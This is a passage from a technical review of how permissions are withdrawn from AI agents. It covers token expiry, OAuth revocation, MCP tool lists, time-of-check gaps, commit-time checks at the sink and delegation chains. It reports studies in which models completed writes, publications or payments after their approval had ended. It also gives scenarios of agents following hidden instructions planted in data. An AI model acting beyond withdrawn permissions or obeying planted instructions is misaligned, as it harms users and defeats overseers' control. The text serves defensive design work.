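After the runtime calls `revoke()`, the planner still has its forwarder but can no longer use it to reach the object. Miller and colleagues accept that this revokes only the access the capability gave, not the capability itself. Every copy of the forwarder also stops working, because all the copies depend on the same link. Redell described this method in 1974, and Terse Systems' *Managing Capabilities* gives its usual modern name, the caretaker.

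A caretaker adds a step to every call and has to keep running for as long as the grant lasts. The operating systems KeyKOS and EROS reduced the delay by remembering where each chain of forwarders led. A caretaker works only if the holder has no other route to the object. An agent's runtime is well placed to act as a caretaker because it already handles the planner's calls, but it can't stop an agent from using a separate token it has found on disk, as the PocketOS agent did.

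The cryptographer Peter Gutmann (2015) objected to *Capability Myths Demolished* in a mailing-list post, arguing that anyone can "demolish" a myth with carefully chosen examples and theoretical solutions that need not work in practice. This warning is fair for capability systems in general, but it applies less to the caretaker, which programmers had built into working systems. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, explain why earlier proofs seemed to rule out revocation. The proofs covered only which programs held which references and left out what a program placed between the holder and the object could do.

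The claim that capabilities can't be revoked is false for handles that a runtime looks up, but it is nearly true of signed certificates and tokens that a service checks on its own. The holder can copy them freely, and the service can check the signature without asking anyone, so the issuer may be unable to stop a copy from working. Miller and colleagues had not heard of anyone putting forwarders around such certificates in practice. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) write in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* that revoking a token is "extremely hard or even impossible" if the receiver validates it entirely offline.

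### Fifty-six stale minutes

Suppose the runtime gives the assistant write access to document 17 at minute 0, and the store confirms the share at minute 4. A 60-minute access token would remain usable for 56 minutes after it was no longer needed, while a five-minute token would remain usable for only one.

The stale period is only one minute partly by luck. If the share had happened at minute 6, the runtime would have needed a second token at minute 5, and that token would have stayed valid for four minutes after the share. With tokens issued back to back, the stale period can be almost as long as a token's life, and it averages half a token's life if the work is equally likely to end at any moment. Shorter-lived tokens reduce the stale period but require more renewals. An hour's work needs one 60-minute token or twelve 5-minute ones, and a failed renewal interrupts the work.

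Expiry also depends on the store's clock, which the store compares with the time in the token. If that clock is two minutes slow, the 5-minute token works until minute 7. The advantage is that the store can stop accepting the token without contacting the issuer.

An epoch check uses a counter instead of a clock. The runtime stores a number with the grant and copies it into the handle. When the work ends, the runtime raises the stored number, and the old handle no longer matches:

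```
minute 0    grant for document 17: epoch 8     handle: epoch 8
minute 4    store confirms the share           grant: epoch 9
next call   handle has epoch 8                 refused
```

PORTICO works in a similar way. If several handles share one stored number, raising that number cancels them all at once. Every call requires a lookup, which takes little time when one program does all the checking. If the runtime runs as several copies, each copy has to receive the new number, and one that caches results for 30 seconds may keep accepting a cancelled handle for that long.

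In the fourth method, the issuer keeps a record of cancelled tokens. It can publish this record as a revocation list, which services download periodically, or answer a status query whenever a service receives a token. If the store downloads the list every two minutes, it may accept the old token until almost minute 6. A status query avoids this delay but adds a network request to every call. If the issuer doesn't answer, the store must either refuse legitimate work or risk accepting a cancelled token. Subramanian and Sengupta think quick revocation usually justifies the time a status check adds.

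They also describe a more elaborate alternative, a cryptographic accumulator, which is a short published value that represents all valid tokens. Each token carries a proof that it belongs to the set, and the proof fails once the issuer removes the token and publishes a new value. The service doesn't have to download a list of tokens, but it still needs the latest value, and Subramanian and Sengupta warn that the cryptography is complex to manage.

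| Method | When write access ends | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token | Minute 60 | The store's clock is right |
| 5-minute token | Minute 5 | The store's clock is right, and the issuer is reachable for renewals |
| Caretaker | Next call after minute 4 | Every call goes through the caretaker, which is running and reachable |
| Epoch check | Next call after minute 4 | Every checker has the current number |
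| Revocation list, downloaded every two minutes | By minute 6 | Downloads succeed |
| Status query | Next call after minute 4 | The issuer is reachable on every call, and the store doesn't reuse old answers |

The location of the check matters as much as the method. An epoch check in the runtime cannot stop someone from copying a token out of the runtime and sending it directly to the store. A short-lived token limits that damage, but it still works after the task ends until it expires. Using both blocks access through the runtime immediately and limits how long a copied token can work.

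### Revoking an OAuth token

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), usually called RFC 7009, defines a standard way to cancel OAuth tokens. An application that no longer needs a token sends it to a web address run by the issuer. The issuer checks that it gave the token to that application, then invalidates the token. It may also cancel related tokens and the underlying grant.

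The standard requires issuers to support cancelling refresh tokens but only recommends that they support cancelling access tokens. If an issuer can't cancel access tokens, cancelling the refresh token prevents renewals, but the current access token keeps working. In the document example, a runtime that cancelled only the refresh token at minute 4 could leave a 60-minute access token usable until minute 60.

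Even when the issuer does cancel the access token, the store may continue to accept it. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe two designs. In one, the token is a handle for a record that the issuer keeps. The store checks the token with the issuer on each call, so the issuer can stop it immediately. In the other, the token is self-contained. It lists its own permissions and expiry time and carries a signature, so the store can confirm that the contents are genuine without contacting the issuer. Cancelling the token updates the issuer's records but doesn't change the token's signature or expiry time, so the store goes on accepting it unless the issuer notifies the store separately. The standard leaves that notification to each system's designers and suggests short-lived access tokens as an alternative.

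A success code from the issuer doesn't prove that the token was cancelled. The issuer returns the same code for a token it has just cancelled and for one it doesn't recognize, because an invalid token is already useless. A runtime that sends a damaged copy of the token would get a success code while the real token still worked. A cancellation may also reach some servers later than others, although the standard asks implementers to keep that delay short. If the issuer replies that it is unavailable, the application has to assume that the token still exists and try again later.

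This procedure is for an application revoking its own tokens, and the standard isn't designed to counter theft. A security team that suspects a theft may not know which tokens exist. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft standard, proposes a request that a security tool could send to cancel all of a user's tokens. The user would have to log in again before the issuer created new ones. That could help after a breach like the one at Drift, but it would cancel far more access than necessary when the goal is to end write access to one document.

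### What the planner still sees

The name of a removed tool stays in the conversation, as an old handle does, so the planner may call it again. The call will succeed if the runtime runs any tool whose name it recognizes without checking the current permissions.

Saved chats preserve handles, which Alexander (2026) counts as an advantage in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, the proposal that removed sessions from the Model Context Protocol. A user can reopen a conversation on another device, and the model can continue with the same shopping basket. But a stale handle for document 17 would also come back, even long after the work had ended.

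Alexander recommends that the server return a specific error when it rejects an old handle, such as "basket bsk_a1b2c3 has expired" instead of "invalid argument". The model can then create a new basket rather than repeat the failed call. A revoked permission needs a different message, because the planner shouldn't be able to restore its own access. The runtime could reply that write access to document 17 ended after the share and that further changes need a new request from the user.

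Keeping the tool list current is difficult because clients save copies of it. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Caching* specification (2026), a server sets how many milliseconds a client may treat the list as fresh, and the client counts them on its own clock from when the list arrives. The specification's example uses five minutes. With that setting, a client that fetches the list at minute 3 may continue to show the write tool until minute 8, even if the server removes it at minute 4.

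The server can shorten this delay with a list-changed notice, which immediately makes the saved copy stale. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* specification (2026), the notice goes only to clients that have subscribed to changes in the tool list, and a subscription ends when the connection drops. A client that misses the notice may keep using its copy until the freshness period ends. If a network error then prevents it from fetching a new list, it may continue with the old one.

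Some clients may ignore the notice. In *MCP*, a feature request on Cursor's forum, a user reports that Cursor's command-line program didn't fetch the list again after receiving the notice, so new tools stayed unavailable until the user restarted the session. The same fault would leave removed tools in the client's list. This is one user's report about one program, but it shows why a server shouldn't rely on the notice to end access.

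The July release also limits when a server may change its tool list. Previously, a server could add tools after a call such as `connect_database`. Alexander's proposal ended this, so the list can no longer change as a side effect of another request. A server that removed its write tool only because a share had succeeded would seem to break this rule. A server may still offer a shorter list when the next request carries a credential with fewer permissions, and the runtime can always show the planner only part of the list.

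Editing the list can also make the next model call more expensive. Many model providers store the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuse them when the next request begins with exactly the same text. Tool descriptions usually come near the start, before the conversation, so removing one forces the model to process the whole conversation again. If the conversation has reached 30,000 words and the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for reused text, those words cost as much as 3,000 new ones when the list is unchanged. After an edit near the start, the user pays full price for nearly all 30,000.

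Masking avoids this problem by leaving the tool list unchanged and preventing the model from choosing certain tools. A language model writes in small pieces, selecting each one from many candidates. The software running the model can exclude the pieces that would spell the name of a withdrawn tool. This requires control over how the model generates text, which a developer has when running an open-weight model but may not have through a provider's service. The withdrawn tool's description remains in the prompt, where it takes up space and may still influence the planner.

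Masking a tool's name doesn't help when the planner still needs that tool for another object. If the assistant has finished document 17 but is still revising document 18, the write tool has to stay available. The runtime can instead keep the same read, write and share tools and check the handle in each call. When it closes the grant for document 17, it adds a short note at the end of the conversation. This leaves the earlier text unchanged, so the provider can reuse the computation it has already done on that text. The runtime refuses the old handle even if the planner ignores the note.

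### What the record has to keep

The runtime needs a record of who granted each permission, as well as a list of what the agent can do now, to refuse the right calls. This is because two agents with the same access today can end up with different access after a revocation, as the case of the manager's export permission showed.

In ResidualAuth, Choi and colleagues work out how much information a system must keep to get every later decision right. Without revocation, a system with N agents and r kinds of permission needs roughly r × N yes-or-no facts, one for each agent and permission. If people and agents can grant and revoke permissions freely, it needs on the order of r × N² facts, because it must track who granted each permission. Ten agents and one kind of permission would require about 10 facts without revocation and up to about 100 with it.

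A database can easily store 100 facts, but a model summarizing a long conversation may drop the one that matters. It may leave out a second grant, for example, because that grant changes nothing until someone revokes the first. Choi and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on 32 pairs of cases that required opposite decisions. With the full history, it answered both cases correctly in 30 pairs. With a short extract, it got none of the pairs right. The two extracts in each pair were identical, so the model could not have told the cases apart by reasoning alone.

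In another test, Qwen and Gemma, two open-weight models, kept their own records as events arrived. They then had to decide whether a permission was still valid after a later revocation.

| Information available | Qwen: correct pairs out of 96 | Gemma: correct pairs out of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact record kept by software | 94 | 88 |
| Full history | 90 | 86 |
| Record written by the model | 57 | 61 |

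The exact record always fit in the space the models had, so lack of space doesn't explain their errors. Some of the models' records were wrong or unreadable. When permissions had expired, Gemma's records passed the researchers' checks in 30 of 32 pairs, but Gemma answered only 15 of those 30 correctly. The cases were artificial and the test used only two models, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

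Choi and colleagues also compared two ways of acting on a model's decision. Qwen attempted eight unauthorized actions in each set of 128 cases. Software that relied on its decisions alone carried out all eight, while software that checked the record first carried out none. The check blocked Qwen's wrong decisions but didn't improve its judgment.

### Cloudflare's proposal for one task run

Cloudflare, which lost data in the Drift thefts, has proposed a design that ties permissions to a single run of a task. Silverlock describes it for the company in *The Agent Access Model*. When a task starts, one component issues a credential that names the agent, the person it acts for and the task. The credential expires by the time the task ends. It works only with a secret key that the runtime holds and that never reaches the model, so a thief who copies only the credential can't use it.

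An approved template and the permissions of the person or system starting the task limit what the run may do. During the run, its permissions can shrink but never grow, a rule Silverlock calls the Trust Ratchet. Neither renewing a credential nor getting a person's approval can restore a removed permission. Work that needs the permission again has to start as a new task.

Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a payment company's report with two internal ledgers every night and posts a summary to the finance team. At first, the agent may also contact the payment company's support desk. Once the agent fetches the protected report, the runtime withholds it from the model and removes the agent's access to the payment company and its support desk. The runtime releases the report to the model only after every component that enforces permissions has stopped using the old rules, cleared any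 saved decisions and confirmed that it has the new version. If the agent later follows hidden instructions in a ledger and tries to attach account histories to a support case, the runtime refuses the call, and the network separately blocks a direct connection.

The runtime releases the data only after every component has confirmed. This addresses a weakness of an epoch check spread over several machines, where one machine may still have the old number. The drawback is that a single component that fails to respond stops the work. Silverlock also predicts that broad rules will block some harmless activity.

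The ratchet is mainly meant to prevent data leaks, so it typically triggers when the agent reads something sensitive. A policy could also make sharing document 17 a trigger, which would remove write access at minute 4. If the user noticed a typo after that, correcting it would require a new task.

The design is a proposal by a company whose network products could supply several of its parts. Silverlock reports no measurements of the design's security, its delays or how often it blocks legitimate work. Silverlock also leaves open how an agent should serve several people with different permissions. An answer the agent saved while working for one person could reveal information that another isn't allowed to see.

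### Retiring a handle

For the office assistant, the runtime could retire the write handle for document 17 in this order:

1. Confirm from the store, not the planner, that the share succeeded.
2. Close the grant and raise its epoch before checking another call from the planner. If several copies of the runtime check calls, block writes to document 17 until each copy has cleared its saved decisions and confirmed the new number.
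3. Look for other live grants that allow the assistant to write to document 17, and close any that served the same purpose.
4. Cancel the refresh token and the access token behind the handle, unless other work still needs them. If the issuer is unavailable, try again. If the store accepts self-contained tokens, record when the last one expires and treat the access as live until then.
5. Add a note to the conversation that write access has ended, and return a clear refusal if the planner sends the old handle.
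6. Test the old handle through the runtime and the old token directly at the store, using a write that would do no harm if it succeeded. Record when each one stopped working.

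## What if permission ends after a call has been prepared or sent?

Raising an epoch or cancelling a token stops the next call. It does nothing about a call that has already passed the check and is on its way to the store. Suppose the user approves sharing document 17 with the client, then notices a wrong price and withdraws the approval:

```
0.0 s    runtime reads the approval to share document 17: valid
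0.9 s    planner prepares the share call
1.2 s    user withdraws the approval
1.7 s    store sends the link to the client
```

The approval was valid when the runtime read it, and the store carried out a well-formed request from an account that is allowed to share documents. The store reports success even though the client receives a contract with the wrong price.

This is a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw, in which a condition changes after a program checks it but before the program acts on it. The classic example is swapping a file for a symbolic link after a program checks the file but before it opens it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first study of such flaws in LLM agents. Lilienthal and Hong reviewed by hand 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls, and judged that 56 could go wrong if something changed between a call that reads data and a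 later call that relies on the result. The gap between calls averaged 1.7 seconds in their tests on a chat service, which is long for a computer, because the model has to interpret one result before it writes the next call.

Lilienthal and Hong tried three remedies. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor for risky pairs of tools caught at most a quarter of the vulnerable sequences, because it relied only on the tools' descriptions. Combining two tools into one, so that the model has nothing to interpret between them, cut the gap to 0.07 seconds. With all three remedies in place, the share of runs with the flaw fell from 12% to 8%, a drop of about three runs out of 66.

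Another program can still change something during the fused call's 0.07-second gap, even though the paper describes the call as atomic, which should mean that nothing can happen between its parts. A shorter gap makes accidents rarer, but an attacker who can try repeatedly may just need more attempts. To close the gap, the service that applies the effect has to run the check in the same step.

Research on this problem in agents is recent. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, counted only two papers on it. The second paper found that ten browser agents had the problem, because a web page can change after an agent plans an action but before it acts.

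### When the document hasn't changed

Many services already guard against one kind of outdated call, a write based on an old version of a document. The service gives each document a version number, the caller sends the number it read, and the service rejects the write if the number has changed. Web requests can do this with the `If-Match` header. The service compares the numbers and writes in one step, so no other edit can happen in between.

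This doesn't help in the timeline above, because withdrawing an approval doesn't edit the document. Document 17 has the same version number throughout. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested this situation with two services, one holding approvals and the other holding support tickets. In each run, an agent prepared a change to a ticket at version 7. In the runs that matter here, the approval then ended while the ticket stayed at version 7. The outcome depended only on the defence and on when the approval ended:

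| Defence | Approval ends before the last check | Approval ends after the last check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Change applied | Change applied |
| Version check by the ticket service | Change applied | Change applied |
| Second look at both services before the write | Refused | Change applied |
| Single-use permission from the approval service, used up in the write | Refused | Refused |

A second look narrows the gap, much as a fused tool does, but leaves it open.

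An approval can also stay valid after the file it covers has changed. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) produced this failure in an approval system for coding agents in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*. One session queued a write to a file and waited for approval. A second session changed the file, and the first session's write then replaced the newer text. Nobody had revoked the first session's approval. The software checked the user, the path, the operation and the version of the permission, but not the version of the file.

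This failure occurred in the only live run that reached this exact situation, so we know it's possible but not how common it is. In 300 scripted cases, comparing the file's current version with the approved one blocked all 160 conflicting writes and allowed all 140 valid ones. Zhang and colleagues point out that an expiry time can't replace this comparison, which must happen in the same step as the write.

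### One justification for one effect

The component that makes an effect lasting is the sink. For the office assistant it is the document store, and for other agents it may be a database, a mail server or a code host. To commit an effect is to make it lasting. In Santos-Grueiro's scheme, commit-time authorization, the sink commits an effect only if a single justification meets five conditions at that moment:

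- The grant is live, so nobody has withdrawn the approval and it has not expired.
- The premises are current. If the user approved sharing version 7 of document 17, the document is still at version 7.
- The dependencies are ready, such as a legal review that has to come first.
- The binding is exact, meaning that the approval covers this document, this recipient and this content.
- The path is eligible. A run that somebody has cancelled can't commit anything, even with a good approval.

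The requirement for a single justification is easy to miss. In Santos-Grueiro's example, an agent wants to change ticket 42. Somebody gives approval 3 for the change while the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and somebody gives approval 4 for the same change at that version but later withdraws it.

| | Is the approval live? | Does it concern the current version? |
|---|---|---|
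| Approval 3 | Yes | No, version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No, withdrawn | Yes, version 8 |

A program that checks each condition separately wrongly concludes that version 8 has a live approval. It finds that approval 3 is live and that approval 4 concerned version 8, but neither approval meets both conditions. The first approver might have objected to the edit that led to version 8.

If the program judges each approval as a whole, both fail and the sink refuses. If approval 4 were still live, it would pass by itself despite the outdated approval 3. In a test with LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, removing the rule that all evidence must belong to one approval let such a combined write through. Santos-Grueiro found the combination only in cases built to show it, not in any published flaw, so it is more a design risk than a known cause of harm.

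CommitGate, the monitor built for the study, checks the justifications before the call reaches the sink and picks one that is complete. This first check is provisional. The sink then decides in the same transaction as the effect:

```
in one transaction:
    for each justification offered:
        if it meets all five conditions now:
            apply the effect and stop
    refuse
```

While the transaction runs, no other program can change the approval or the document. A withdrawal therefore comes either before the transaction, in which case the sink refuses, or after it, in which case the effect took place with permission. Santos-Grueiro used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that no unjustified effect gets through in a model of this design. The proof assumes that every write goes through the sink and that the check and the write are one indivisible step. It also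 doesn't show that the policy lists the right conditions.

A policy can make an approval depend on more than it needs to. If the premise is the version of the whole ticket, a new comment cancels an approval that had nothing to do with comments. In one set of tests, the protected sinks refused all nine harmless cases when any change in the service could cancel an approval, and allowed all nine when only changes to the facts behind the effect could.

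### Approvals that covered something else

To see whether deployed products make these mistakes, Santos-Grueiro examined security advisories, which are vendors' notices about flaws they have fixed. Seventeen met selection rules set before the reading began. Thirteen of these concern OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and two each concern the coding agents Cursor and Claude Code.

In five of the 17, an approval remained valid after something it depended on had changed. OpenClaw, for example, could run an approved script after somebody had rewritten it. In another, the operator tightened the policy while an approved action waited in a queue, and the action still ran.

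The other twelve flaws did not depend on anything changing, because the approval never covered what the product did. Cursor showed users a command but hid some of its arguments. Claude Code could use the latest code on a branch even though the user had approved the plugin at a fixed commit (a saved state of the code) with the same name. Tying each approval to the exact effect would have prevented these flaws, but faster revocation would not have, since each approval was still in force.

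The 12 to 5 split suggests that designers should fix what an approval covers before working on how quickly it ends. But the split comes mostly from one product and from Santos-Grueiro's own classification. The selection rules also excluded whole groups of flaws, such as commands that the software misread and actions that ran without approval.

### Whether the planner notices

A planner that learns of a withdrawal might stop without any help from the sink. Santos-Grueiro tested this with 18 tasks on local services. The instructions told the model to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the approval or one of those conditions changed, and the sink did not check for this. In one arrangement the model received no signal, in another it received a notice with the result of its preparation step, and in a third it had a tool for looking up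 the current status. The table counts the runs in which the model finished the task through an effect it no longer had permission for:

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

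(Fable has smaller totals because Anthropic's service refused many of its requests as possible cyber misuse.)

The first column overstates the models' carelessness. In 22 of the 36 runs, the model had no tool that could have revealed the change, so finishing the task would always have been unauthorized. In the other 14, rereading the record would have shown the change, but GPT still went ahead in 8 of them and Gemma in 13.

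A notice worked well for the three strongest models but helped Qwen less, largely because Qwen often sent the write together with the preparation step, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped only the models that used it. GPT looked up the status after the change in 34 runs and Sonnet in 12. Notices are worth sending, but only the sink can catch an approval that ends after the planner has received its last message.

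The usual measures of success miss this problem. Santos-Grueiro also used three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark that scores an agent by the final state of a shop's database. When the customer's authorization ended just before the first change, four of the five models still made the change in every run. Those runs got full marks because the scorer has no record of permissions and can't distinguish them from legitimate ones.

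The same thing happened with tested code in a further study, where agents running on OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, fixed old bugs in the Requests library and then published the result. A separate release service held the permissions for staging and for production, where users would get the code. After the agent had read its approval for production, the service silently withdrew it. GPT, Fable and Sonnet made a total of 12 attempts on a path that checked only the state of the code repository, and all 12 reached production. None did on the path that also checked the approval in the same transaction, although all 12 publications with a valid approval went through. Every published version passed the tests, including the unauthorized ones.

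In the 12 runs where the protected path refused to publish to production, these agents published to staging instead 11 times, as their instructions allowed, and stopped once. Qwen and Gemma rarely reached the publishing step, so their runs provide little evidence.

The zero follows from the design, as in the PORTICO tests, so it is less informative than the findings that the check blocked no legitimate publication and that the stronger models found a permitted alternative.

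An agent can also invalidate its own approval. In a LangChain test, all five models sent two writes to a ticket in one message, and both were approved when the ticket was at version 7. The first write changed the ticket to version 8, so the approval for the second no longer matched. LangChain's ordinary approval step carried out the second write anyway, but the protected version of that step blocked it. GPT and Gemma then read the ticket again and obtained a new approval.

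### When another service holds the approval

A sink can check an approval and apply an effect in one transaction only if it controls both records. If a company keeps approvals in one service and documents in another, the document store can check the approval before writing, but the approval may be revoked between the check and the write.

CommitGate handles this with a reservation, a short-lived, single-use permission for one exact effect. The approval service issues it after checking the approval, and the document store uses it up in the same transaction as the write. The reservation is the last defence listed in the table of the two ticket services.

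A reservation can still be used for a short time after the approval is withdrawn. In one test, the approval service issued a reservation at time 10 that expired at time 12. Somebody withdrew the approval at time 11, but the store still accepted the reservation until time 12. A developer who wants withdrawals to take effect immediately needs reservations that the approval service can cancel, or a transaction that spans the approval service and the store.

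Shorter reservations reduce this delay but expire before slow clients can use them. When 16 workers shared one process, they typically took 342 milliseconds to use a reservation, so almost no 100-millisecond reservations succeeded. Giving each worker its own process cut that time to about 21 milliseconds, and roughly 96% succeeded when the workers were changing different tickets.

CommitGate's admission check took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than that of a simpler program that made the same checks and used the same reservations. The difference therefore measures the time added by CommitGate's way of packaging evidence, not the time taken by checking at commit. The whole procedure, including the calls to both services, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, which is small compared with the second or more that a model needs to write a call.

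### One approval and two payments

A permission meant for one use should end when the agent uses it. That is difficult when the agent can't tell whether the first attempt worked. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who confirms one transfer of $500. The runtime issues a single-use token and the bank makes the transfer, but the bank's reply gets lost. The agent asks again, and the runtime issues a new token because the old one is spent. The bank then pays a second time, even though each token was used only once.

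Agents often repeat a request when they don't know whether the first one succeeded. In tests of models from three families on 282 high-risk actions with an uncertain outcome, the agent proposed an equivalent action in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% after a lost reply and 46% after a timeout. A rule about which actions are acceptable can't prevent this, since the repeat is as acceptable as the original. Progent, the policy language for tool calls, let through every such repeat in these tests.

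The remedy, CapLease, counts uses of the user's confirmation instead of uses of a token. It keeps a lasting record for each confirmed action, and any further request for the same action leads back to that record. The record moves through three states:

```
issued       user has confirmed: pay $500, once
prepared     runtime claims the one payment and stores key 9f3c
             runtime sends the request to the bank with key 9f3c
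             (the reply is lost; the runtime crashes and restarts)
             runtime finds the record and resends with key 9f3c
             bank recognizes 9f3c and returns the first receipt
committed    runtime stores the receipt
```

An idempotency key is a label that lets a service recognize a repeated request and return the earlier result instead of acting again. Only one worker can move a record from issued to prepared, so two workers can't both claim the payment. In 12,000 trials, the researchers killed and restarted the software at twelve different points, and no duplicate effects occurred as long as the receiving service honoured the key. Duplicates did occur when the service ignored it. A ledger on a central server with the same records did equally well, so the protection comes from the lasting record, not from a special kind of token.

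CapLease also has to recognize when two calls mean the same thing. "500 dollars" and "500.00 USD" should lead to one record, but payments to two suppliers with similar names should not. In a test of 648 pairs, rules written for each tool reduced the share of equivalent calls that went unrecognized from 13.9% to 0.9%.

Revocation works only while a record is in the issued state. If the user withdraws the confirmation before the runtime claims the payment, the payment can't start. Once the record is prepared, recovery continues with the same key, which is sensible if the bank may already have paid. But if the runtime crashes after preparing the payment and before sending it, and the user then withdraws the confirmation, the restarted runtime will apparently send the payment for the first time after the withdrawal. A commit-time check at the bank would stop this by testing whether the approval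 is still valid, whereas the runtime's record limits how often the approval can be used.

### Recovery plans that outlast their permission

Agents also prepare actions in advance when a tool fails and they look for another way to finish the task. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGUS, which tests the agent's replacement plan on a copy of the relevant data. If the plan keeps the required protections, such as scanning a file before uploading it, ARGUS gives it a single-use identifier, and the agent can then submit the plan for execution.

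Permission may end between the trial and the execution. Ma and colleagues compared two versions of ARGUS on files, uploads, database queries and payments. The static version used the permissions in place when the session began. The live version checked the current permission with the host system before every sensitive operation. In 112 scripted cases, the permission changed before execution, for example because it expired, was narrowed or belonged to a different user. The live version rejected all 112 operations and the static version rejected none.

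The static version could not detect these changes, so its result of zero was certain in advance. The test confirms that the live check worked at every sensitive operation it covered, including direct tool calls outside the plan. In 16 of the 112 cases, the permission had not ended, but ARGUS refused because the authorization service was unavailable and it couldn't confirm the permission.

The live version completed all 16 recoveries in which the permission stayed valid, and another 16 after the agent had refreshed outdated evidence, so its perfect score didn't come from refusing everything. All the cases ran on one machine, with scripted steps in place of a model. Ma and colleagues note that ARGUS depends on nothing changing between its final check and the effect. Across separate services, it would have the same gap as any other check outside the sink.

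### Sinks that can't check, and effects that can't end

All of these designs need help from the sink. The document store has to test the approval as it writes, or the bank has to recognize a repeated key. Many services offer neither. An ordinary mail server accepts a message from a logged-in account and has no place to look up whether the user still wants it sent. A gateway that holds the login can check the approval just before passing the message on. This shortens the gap to the time between the gateway's check and the server's acceptance but can't remove it. (Work that several providers have already queued is harder still to stop.)

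The sink also depends on what other software reports. Santos-Grueiro changed the component that looks up current facts so that it reported outdated facts as current, and CommitGate's first check then passed every bad effect. In the CapLease tests, mislabelling a tool that makes changes as read-only let through 9,302 of 9,584 unsafe actions.

Withdrawing permission doesn't undo an effect that has already happened. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) places the boundary at the commit point, after which the tool can't take the effect back by itself. For an email, this is the moment the tool hands it over for delivery. After that, the user can only compensate for the effect. A bank may return a payment and a document store can disable a link, but a client who has opened document 17 has already seen the price.

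Compensating for a mistaken call also needs permission. If the runtime removes every right to document 17 as soon as the share succeeds, the assistant can't disable the link when the user notices the mistake a minute later. The runtime could keep the right to disable the link and use it only when the user asks. If the planner kept that right, a later hidden instruction could make it disable the link while clients still need their contracts.

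## How is access withdrawn from sub-agents and background jobs?

In the document task, a single planner has made every call, but many agents split their work. The assistant might ask one sub-agent to edit document 17 and another to check its spelling, or queue a job for a service to run overnight. Each sub-agent or service needs some access and may still be working when the assistant finishes or the user stops it.

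Common agent frameworks do little to limit the access a sub-agent receives. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) ran LangGraph with a scripted agent and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three restricts a hijacked agent's calls by default, so each developer has to add the restriction. The Model Context Protocol is somewhat better because it ties each token to one server, but it has no rule for narrowing a token's access when one agent passes work to another.

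### Passing on less than you have

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, present a system that attaches such a rule to every token. A policy engine outside the model issues short-lived, signed tokens. Each token names one agent, one session, an action and a resource, and it carries an expiry time and a budget, which is the number of calls it allows. An agent can pass a token's permission to a sub-agent only if the child token satisfies five conditions:

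```
child's action      =  parent's action
child's resource    =  parent's resource
child's budget      ≤  parent's budget
child's expiry      ≤  parent's expiry
child's depth       <  parent's depth
```

Depth is how many more times agents may pass the permission on. Under attenuation, the permission can only shrink or stay the same as it moves from agent to agent.

Suppose the policy engine lets the assistant read document 17 six times before minute 10, with a depth of 3. The assistant passes some of this to an editor, the editor to a proofreader, and the proofreader to a spelling checker:

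| Holder | Permission | Calls | Expires | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Read document 17 | 6 | Minute 10 | 3 |
| Editor | Read document 17 | 4 | Minute 8 | 2 |
| Proofreader | Read document 17 | 2 | Minute 6 | 1 |
| Spelling checker | Read document 17 | 1 | Minute 6 | 0 |

The proofreader and the spelling checker can have the same expiry time, but the depth must fall at every step, so the chain ends with the spelling checker. AgentCap compares each child's token with that of its immediate parent, here the proofreader, so it would refuse the spelling checker a token that lasted until minute 7, even though the assistant's token lasts until minute 10. As a result, no token in the chain can exceed the assistant's.

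The action and resource must match exactly, so an agent can't turn a token for a whole folder into a token for one document. The policy engine must therefore set the correct scope when it issues the first token.

The five conditions also don't limit the total number of calls granted to siblings. If the assistant gave an editor and a translator four reads each, both tokens would be valid, but together they would allow eight reads when the assistant itself had only six. An extra payment would do more harm than two extra reads. In AgentCap's sample banking policy, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and allows one call, and a separate rule lets supervisors delegate to workers up to three levels deep. If the parent's and child's calls were counted separately, the agents could make the same payment twice. A single counter for the whole chain would prevent this, but the conditions don't require one.

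### Revoking part of a chain

When the spelling checker tries to read the document, AgentCap's gateway follows the chain from the checker's token back to the one the policy engine issued. It checks each token's signature and limits, and whether it has been revoked. If the runtime revokes the editor's token at minute 3, the proofreader and the spelling checker lose access at their next call, while the assistant keeps its access. The runtime doesn't need to find or notify the two sub-agents.

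Sub-agents can still exchange information after losing access. AgentCap lets agents message one another, but a message doesn't transfer permissions. A token copied into a message doesn't work for an agent outside the chain or in another session.

AgentCap can also withdraw access from an agent that behaves suspiciously. By default, each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and every refused or abnormal call multiplies the score by 0.7. Two such calls in a row reduce the score to 0.39, and the agent loses its write permissions. A third reduces it to 0.27, and the agent loses all its remaining permissions.

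The trust score recovers slowly because each normal call closes only 1% of the gap between the current score and 1. After one refusal, an agent that started at 0.8 needs 79 normal calls to reach 0.8 again. The sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for payments, so with the default settings a single refusal would block the agent's payments until then. An attacker who can provoke a few refused calls could therefore stop a sub-agent from doing legitimate work.

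### What the AgentCap tests covered

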